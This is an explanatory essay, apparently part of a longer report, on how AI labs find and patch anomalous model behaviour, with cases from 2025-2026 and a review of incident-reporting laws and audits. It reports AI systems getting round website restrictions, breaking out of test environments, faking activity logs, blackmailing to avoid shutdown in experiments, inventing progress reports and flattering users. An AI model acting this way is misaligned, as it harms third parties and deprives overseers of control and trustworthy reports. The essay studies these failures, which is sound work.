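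A chatbot gives some poor answers even when everything works, which makes a small fault hard to detect. Suppose 5 per cent of answers are normally poor and Anthropic checks 1,000 a day. It would expect about 50 poor answers, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 7 in either direction. A fault that spoils 1 per cent of answers would raise the expected number to about 60, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation, while one that spoils 16 per cent would raise it to about 200, far outside that range.

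The faults also overlapped in time and produced different symptoms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. Some people suspected Anthropic of serving a weaker model to save money. The company denied this in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), writing that it never lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load".

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, states on 12 September that the company had found and dealt with each root cause. In its postmortem five days later, Anthropic admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice the problems, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported, and described new tests to catch such faults sooner.

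This case resembles Microsoft's lost clicks more than GPT-4o's flattery. The faults were in ordinary software, not in anything Claude had learned, so retraining it would not have helped. The engineers could find and correct the faults once they had worked out that there were three.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking into the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check.

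OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. The model mostly used the words in metaphors, such as calling a small software fault a little goblin. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this did not look especially alarming at the time, and the company did not pursue it. Engineers usually detect a faulty model through a falling test score that they can link to a recent change, but the goblin metaphors did not lower test scores.

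GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and mentioned the creatures even more. Some users said the word turned up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI investigated again and this time found the cause.

The investigators began by checking where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and one of the options was called "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives:

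(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 78

Responses from the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. If the model had been copying an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across responses.

The playful prompt explained part of this, but it had not changed in a way that would account for more goblins with each new model. The investigators suspected the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without a goblin or gremlin, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

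An unbiased signal would favour the creatures in about half the datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it had checked, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 in favour. If each dataset were a fair coin toss, 16 or more out of 21 would happen only about once in 75 attempts. The preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the percentage doesn't show how large the difference in scores was.

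This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was used. The investigators tracked the rate of mentions during training and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 10 to 30 mentions per 1,000 answers, the rate without it might have risen from 0.2 to 0.6. The model had learned the habit with the prompt and also used it without the prompt.

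OpenAI then found that the habit could reinforce itself. The company reuses some answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When rewarded answers mentioned goblins, the reused examples did too, and the model trained on them mentioned goblins more often. A small preference can grow quickly in this loop. If mentioning a goblin makes an answer just 20 per cent more likely to become an example, five rounds of reuse make a rare habit about 2.5 times as common (1.2⁵).

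A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found irrelevant mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

There is good evidence that the reward was faulty, but less direct evidence of how the habit spread. Another change in training could have raised the rate with and without the prompt at the same time. OpenAI could have tested this by training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, but it did not report doing so.

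OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered answers containing creature words out of the training data. These last two changes addressed the cause, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew what the cause was. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

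OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures as soon as they began testing it in Codex. The company responded by telling the model, twice in its standing instructions, to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This didn't remove the underlying habit, as anyone could confirm with a command OpenAI later published that starts Codex without the instruction.

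The instructions for Codex were public, and people soon found the ban. Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* places the discovery one day before OpenAI's explanation, which is dated 29 April 2026. By then OpenAI had known about the habit for five months and had already found its cause. The timing suggests public attention prompted the explanation, but the company may have been preparing one anyway.

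If OpenAI had sorted its November figures by personality, it might have found the connection four months earlier and kept the goblin references out of GPT-5.5. But nobody had much reason to investigate the rise of one harmless word. The same reward could have favoured a more harmful behaviour, without an odd word to alert OpenAI's staff. OpenAI said the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour.

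### Unintended actions on real websites

By 2026 labs were also using their models as agents, which carry out tasks by operating software and websites. A mistake by an agent can affect people who have never used the model.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House but did not name any of the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

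Anthropic also lists cases in which Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website. A chatbot's user sees a strange answer at once and can complain, but there may be nobody watching when an agent fills in a form, and the people who receive it may not know that it came from a model.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is suppression, because it stops Claude from reaching real websites during tests but leaves its tendency to get around restrictions unchanged. Walmart did something similar when it switched off its film recommendations. The change also makes Anthropic's tests less realistic, so they may miss behaviour that appears only on the live web.

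Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents from that year, in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were set up incorrectly and Claude did have access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases in about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a task). Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July.

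That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan for signs of an internet connection picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

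The wider search was an audit far larger than companies could have attempted when people had to read each record. But Anthropic ran it only after an outside organisation's request exposed the gap in the first search. It also relied on Claude to judge its own behaviour, so both searches could have missed a type of misconduct that Claude didn't recognise.

Outsiders discovered another incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had exceeded the limits of a security test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October, together with an independent report.

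Anthropic put safeguards in place while it was still looking for the causes of the anomalous behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors tests as they run, blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect and alerts a person. Such a program can work without anyone knowing why the model attempted the action.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the calculations inside models, now puts more effort into tracing unwanted behaviour to its root cause. Researchers auditing one model before its release traced its unprompted replies in Russian to badly formatted training data, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into written explanations.

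Investigators may come to depend on such tools. They have often relied on the reasoning that models write out before acting, but Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model can solve far more problems without writing its reasoning down. If the written reasoning is missing or incomplete, investigators have to look for the motive in the model's internal calculations, which are much harder to read.

### Whether a narrow fix carries over

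A lab that finds its model misbehaving in a test can train it on similar situations until it passes the test. Whether the model then behaves better elsewhere depends on what it learned from the examples.

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The people and companies in the scenario were fictional, and Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used this test and two similar ones, about sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime, to compare ways of correcting an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

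They first tried the most obvious remedy, writing thousands of scenarios like those in the tests and training the model on answers in which it did not misbehave. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
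| The same, with more of the model's ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. In the advice examples in the last row, a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. These had little in common with the tests, but they worked just as well as the examples with reasons and used about one twenty-eighth as much text.

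The difference became clearer when Kutasov and colleagues audited the model's behaviour more broadly, in situations unlike the training scenarios. Training on imitations of the tests had not reduced misbehaviour there, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, showed the same pattern. It had been trained on imitations of the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests themselves, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models that had not been trained this way.

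Training a model on a safety test is therefore a risky patch. An engineer who subtracts half a star from every horror film can still use other films to check the recommender, but a lab that trains its model to pass a safety test loses much of the test's value as a warning, while the problem it was meant to detect may remain. Kutasov and colleagues accept such training for narrow faults, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards, but they thought the blackmail was a sign of a much wider failure.

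Anthropic also looked for the cause of the behaviour. Its training might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, as OpenAI's had rewarded goblins, either in the part meant to make Claude behave well or in the part meant to make it more capable. Or the training might not have covered this kind of situation. Anthropic concluded that this gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model acted as an agent and could use tools such as email. Without relevant training, it seems to have relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

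Several results support this. If the rewards had been encouraging blackmail, reinforcement learning would probably have undone the improvements, but it did not. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training reduced the misbehaviour, even when the model did not need the tools. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced it, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In one experiment, training on such stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

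The experiments used older models and mostly Anthropic's own tests, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and habits, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

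The two studies may not contradict each other. Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve results on several tests of the same failure at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the peculiarities of one test. The agents also worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. A training method that makes a model less deceptive on a new deception test has generalised to some extent, but Kutasov and colleagues asked whether it would also prevent kinds of misbehaviour the lab had not thought to test.

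### Using AI to find problems nobody reported

A lab can look for such problems in the ordinary use of its models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which OpenAI uses its models to judge past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it.

The judges first look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then read each one and decide whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. They support their verdict with quotations, rate the severity from 0 to 7 and sort similar cases into groups, so that a person can see which problems recur.

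One judge found a conversation in which ChatGPT had promised to work in the background and invented reports of its progress while the user waited for hours. In another, the user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT, without suggesting a backup, wrote one that deleted entire rows. A third user became annoyed because ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same question. Each message looked harmless, so a reviewer who read only one would have missed the problem.

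Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. They are a good place to look for violations, but most violations may still be elsewhere. Suppose the mood worsens in 100,000 of a million conversations, and 4 per cent of those contain a violation compared with 2 per cent of the rest. If the judges examined only the conversations in which the mood worsened, they would find at most 4,000 with violations and miss the other 18,000.

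The judges can notice mistakes that the user has overlooked, but only after something else in the conversation has upset the user. They are therefore especially likely to miss flattery. People liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, at least in the A/B test, and a user who enjoys bad advice may stay cheerful throughout the conversation.

OpenAI tested whether the method could detect known differences between models. The judges found, for example, that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o, which matched users' complaints that it was less warm. In a separate comparison with human experts, newer models were better judges than older ones. They found more of the real problems while avoiding false alarms, and their severity ratings were closer to the experts'.

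The judges explain what went wrong in a conversation, but not what in the model's training caused it. To find out why ChatGPT invents progress reports, someone still has to search the reward signals and training data, as OpenAI's investigators did for the goblins.

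## Whether the older habits predict what frontier labs will do

The argument for expecting frontier labs to act like the older companies is an analogy. Labs release new versions often, watch usage figures and fear bad publicity, as shops, film services and search engines did, and their models are harder to explain than any ranking formula. The older companies dealt with a bad output first and looked for its cause later, if at all, so by this analogy labs will probably do the same.

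### How far the comparison holds

Frontier labs face much the same pressures as the companies that ran the older systems. Labs release models so often that OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the source of the goblins. A company on that schedule must often decide what to do about odd behaviour before it can fully explain it. OpenAI judged ChatGPT partly by users' ratings, much as Microsoft had judged Bing by queries and revenue. Walmart took down its offensive film pairings within hours, and OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions late on a Sunday night.

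But researchers and governments worry that advanced models could do serious damage, so even a harmless oddity can look like a warning. Labs feel this pressure far more than the older companies did. At OpenAI, a safety researcher asked colleagues to count how often the model mentioned goblins. HMV's staff had no comparable reason to wonder why Kings of Leon appeared beside Miley Cyrus.

Models are also harder to explain than the older systems, but only in what they have learned. Grok's remarks about South Africa, for example, came from an instruction in plain English, and Claude's worse answers in August 2025 came from ordinary server software.

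The argument is weakest in its description of the older companies. Google's search team kept a formula its engineers could read, Microsoft spent months on puzzling experiments, and Amazon eventually corrected the flaw behind its bestseller problem. Companies removed the output before investigating mainly when it offended people and nobody yet knew the cause, as with Walmart's film recommendations. They were more willing to investigate when an anomaly could distort expensive decisions. The history therefore better supports a prediction about how labs will handle embarrassing outputs than one about how they will handle anomalies in general.

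### How teams come to accept an anomaly

Even careful engineers can tolerate behaviour they can't explain. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book on the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The fault lay in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but in the archives she found people who consistently followed NASA's decision-making procedures. Engineers could not observe the seals in flight, so they examined them after the shuttle returned, worked out what had gone wrong and made a fix, such as adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back,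 and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a norm become ordinary within an organisation. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers had learned to "carry on as if nothing was wrong" despite repeated evidence to the contrary. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary by an American health agency, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that did not share it.

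A team that compares each release only with the one before can miss a large change that builds up gradually. Suppose the team investigates a verbal habit if it grows by more than 50 per cent between releases, and it grows by 30 per cent each time. After five releases the habit is 3.7 times as common (1.3⁵), and nobody has investigated. If the team had compared every release with the original, it would have investigated after two releases, when the habit was 69 per cent more common.

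OpenAI's goblins fit this pattern in part, because the company let the first rise pass and looked again only when the next one was bigger. But OpenAI had no rule about goblins to break, whereas NASA had departed from its own safety rules. The flattering version of GPT-4o did break a written rule, but OpenAI went ahead despite testers' unease in a single launch, and normalisation requires repetition. Amazon's adult filter fits the pattern better than either OpenAI case, because staff kept answering complaints about wrongly hidden books as if the filter were working properly.

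The idea is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one, because teams tolerate many anomalies that never do any harm, and sociologists rarely study those cases. Knowing about the process may not prevent it. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the investigators, who included Vaughan, reached findings similar to those on Challenger.

### Six predictions and five cases

To test the analogy, it helps to turn it into predictions that could turn out to be false:

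- *Output first*: the lab's first fix changes or hides the output. This fails if the first fix removes the cause.
- *Outsiders first*: users or journalists notice the behaviour before anyone working for the lab does.
- *Metrics over doubts*: good test results outweigh a worry that nobody can explain. This fails if a lab holds back a release because of such a worry.
- *Common before rare*: labs look for the causes of frequent, measurable anomalies and leave rare ones unexplained.
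- *Explanation after publicity*: the lab explains the behaviour only once the public knows about it.
- *Patches pile up*: the lab adds new corrections and leaves the old ones in place.

The table applies the predictions to the five main cases from 2025 and 2026. "Unknown" means the lab has not published the relevant fact or the case didn't test the prediction. The last column covers Claude's actions on real websites and its break-ins during security tests.

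| Prediction | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok on South Africa | Worse answers from Claude | Goblins | Claude's unintended actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output first | Borne out | Not borne out | Not borne out | Unknown | Borne out |
| Outsiders first | Not borne out | Borne out | Borne out | Unknown | Not borne out |
| Metrics over doubts | Borne out | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Common before rare | Borne out | Borne out | Borne out | Borne out | Not borne out |
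| Explanation after publicity | Borne out | Borne out | Borne out | Borne out | Not borne out |
| Patches pile up | Unknown | Not borne out | Not borne out | Unknown | Borne out |

Of the 30 entries, 14 are borne out, 8 are not and 8 are unknown. Some of these are judgement calls. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before users did, but they did not identify the flattery. In the goblin case, users complained about an overfamiliar tone and an employee had noticed the word "goblin", so it isn't clear who noticed the problem first.

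The output-first prediction did no better than chance, but the labs' responses varied with the source of the behaviour. xAI and Anthropic removed the cause when it lay outside the trained model, in a prompt or in server software. When the behaviour came from the model itself, OpenAI rewrote the prompt and went back to an older version, and Anthropic cut off web access. The goblin entry is unknown because OpenAI has not said whether it retired the Nerdy personality before or after tracing the faulty reward.

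GPT-4o is the only case that tested the prediction that labs will put good metrics ahead of testers' doubts. If OpenAI keeps its promise to change this and holds back a popular model because testers find it slightly off, the prediction will have failed at the company where the evidence for it had been strongest.

Anthropic searched for Claude's break-ins, and the serious incidents it found amounted to about one in 120 million transcripts. This is evidence that labs don't simply ignore rare anomalies. A better rule would be that labs look for causes when an anomaly has serious consequences. Microsoft's puzzles had serious consequences because they recurred. Even a single break-in can have them if it harms another company and brings in the authorities.

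OpenAI's explanation of the goblins is the clearest case of one that followed publicity. Roth reports in *OpenAI talks about not talking about goblins* that OpenAI discussed them after Wired reported the instruction not to mention them. Anthropic announced its break-ins before any journalist had found them, though by then another lab's break-in was already in the news.

### Two reasons to discount the results

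Anyone who has worked on an online service might object that none of this requires a history of recommender systems. When a new release goes wrong, engineers on all kinds of online services restore the old one and investigate afterwards.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to the theory that labs share the particular habits of recommender companies. The alternative is that they behave like any software company. If both theories predict an output-first fix 80 per cent of the time, seeing one leaves the chance at:

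(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5

A behaviour might have a 60 per cent chance of occurring if the recommender theory is right, but only a 20 per cent chance if the alternative is. If the two theories started out equally likely, seeing that behaviour raises the probability that the recommender theory is right from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

The objection holds against the output-first prediction, and probably against the one about publicity. It is weaker for systems that learn from their users, which payroll software usually doesn't do. Bing's managers could have launched a harmful bug because it raised the metrics they cared about, and OpenAI did launch a flattering model that had learned from the same kind of approval its tests measured. Recommenders also learned from clicks on their own suggestions, much as one model learned to mention goblins from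 its own answers. In these cases, the older history provides a specific warning that general software experience might not.

The other objection is that the publicly known cases may be unrepresentative. Suppose a lab has 100 anomalies in a year, finds and fixes 90 privately, and learns of the other 10 from angry users. If only those 10 become public, a researcher will conclude that outsiders always notice first, when they did so in only 10% of cases.

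The bias is worst for the prediction about publicity, which can hardly fail in a collection of public cases. If a lab neither explains an anomaly nor lets it slip, there is no public record of it. We can see the prediction fail only when a lab volunteers an explanation, as Anthropic's interpretability team did when it described tracing a model's stray Russian replies before release. The four "borne out" entries in that row are therefore very weak evidence.

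A lab's silence is also weak evidence that it has had no incidents. In July 2026 KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models getting out of a test environment, and warned that other labs might have had similar incidents without revealing them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Meta had also disclosed one by September.

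### Research and system cards

Frontier labs have tools that the older companies lacked, including interpretability research and AI that can search millions of records. OpenAI describes understanding strange behaviour as an important capability for its research team, whereas Walmart's film department had no such team and probably had no reason to create one.

This difference is serious, as the goblin investigation shows. OpenAI's investigators traced a habit of speech to one reward signal, while the Netflix Prize teams could not find a comparable explanation for *Napoleon Dynamite*. But OpenAI's investigation began only after a second wave of goblins. Better tools make it easier to look for a cause, which should lead labs to explain more anomalies, though someone still has to decide that an oddity is worth the time.

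Labs also publish system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the company tested them. Amazon, by contrast, hid books under an adult policy it had not published on its site. Labs can use system cards to warn users about odd behaviour they found before release, but the cards are less useful for behaviour that appears afterwards, like the goblins, unless the company updates them.

California now requires developers to publish some of this information. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the state's law on frontier AI, which lets developers use a system card as the required transparency report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require developers to list behaviours they could not explain.

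### What the law makes labs report

If labs had to report anomalies to a government, they might explain more of them without the pressure of bad publicity. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

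Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's instructions, Claude's server faults and the goblins seem to fall well below these thresholds. The rule on deception excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it.

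In a much more serious case in summer 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". KQED explains this partly by the exception for evaluations.

The law's wording leaves some room for argument. It makes an exception only for tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. METR, the outside evaluator, found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. It is harder to say whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the state would also have had to be satisfied on that point.

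In the same incident, OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face recognised the attack first. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Even a report that meets the threshold does not have to include a cause. The law requires the report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports through a portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

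The reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed and the cases combined. Legislators may learn from it how often things go wrong, but not whether a particular lab keeps patching the same fault.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. They argue that California still has to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. A high reporting threshold works against that purpose, because the state learns little if an AI system can break into another company without triggering a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying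 with the law.

California is already trying to go further. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement he had vetoed in 2024. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight. By early December, Newsom was planning another order to let agencies prepare to enforce new AI laws before the legislature had passed them, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

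Other states have built on SB 53. New York's law, amended in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (IAPP's *The new frontier*). Illinois has added an audit requirement, which George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center sees as the third part of a coordinated set. These laws may be superseded, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

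The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more kinds of harm. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies with the most capable general models to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and asks for a root cause analysis. That request comes closest to requiring an investigation, but it applies only after serious harm, so a lab could handle nearly all the anomalies in the table as it liked.

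### Outside auditors

An audit can catch faults that fall below a reporting threshold, because an auditor doesn't have to wait for anyone to be hurt. In a White House agreement signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation.

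The signatories, with SpaceX replacing xAI, which it now owns, set dates for these promises on 3 December. By the end of the month each company is to form an internal safety team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then they are also to announce how they will introduce controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

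Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An audit's scope matters as much as the date. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks before then. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and corrected the problem.

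An auditor working under the same terms could describe an anomaly accurately and still not know whether the company had found the root cause or only blocked the symptom. To find out, the auditor would need earlier records, details of the changes the company made, and a chance to test the model without those changes. A lab that expects auditors to ask about root causes has more reason to investigate before they arrive, which would weaken the analogy with Amazon or Walmart. The December commitments don't specify whether auditors will be able to ask this.

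### What makes a language model harder to patch

Labs also differ from the older companies because nobody can list everything a language model might write, and no law can change that. A shop can list everything it sells, so when Amazon blocks a product, it stays blocked. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to check.

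A lab therefore has to block words or descriptions, and both kinds of block miss some cases. A ban on "goblin" still allows "imp". OpenAI's instruction for Codex made an exception for relevant creatures, so the model had to determine which creatures were relevant. Google's autocomplete had a milder form of this problem, since blocking one offensive phrase left many close variants available.

An instruction also makes an output less likely without ruling it out. If 2 per cent of 10 million answers contain an unwanted remark, and a new instruction prevents 99 out of 100 of them, 2,000 answers will still contain it, and any of them could be shared as a screenshot. Because such patches keep failing in public, labs have a stronger reason than shops to look for the cause.

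However, labs will depend more on suppression as models act more on their own, even if their researchers are good at finding causes. Walmart could take down a web page after somebody complained, but a lab can't take back a form that its model has already sent to a government agency. The lab has to stop the action beforehand, as Anthropic's monitoring program is meant to do.

Retraining can address the cause of a fault, but it may also change other behaviour. An engineer who subtracts half a star from horror films doesn't change the ratings predicted for thrillers, at least until someone retrains the system. After references to goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality, OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a learned behaviour stays "neatly scoped to the condition that produced" it. The spread can be useful. For example, training Claude to advise people on ethical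 dilemmas improved its own conduct. Either way, a lab that trains away one fault has to check a lot of behaviour that seemed unrelated.

Older learned rankers had some of this trouble too, since changing one signal could alter the weight of others, but they were usually easier to repair. Once Amazon's engineers had a better formula for related products, they could use it in the next weekly rebuild of the table. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins too late for GPT-5.5, so it relied on the ban in Codex's instructions. A lab can therefore be better than the older companies at finding causes and still leave more patches in place.
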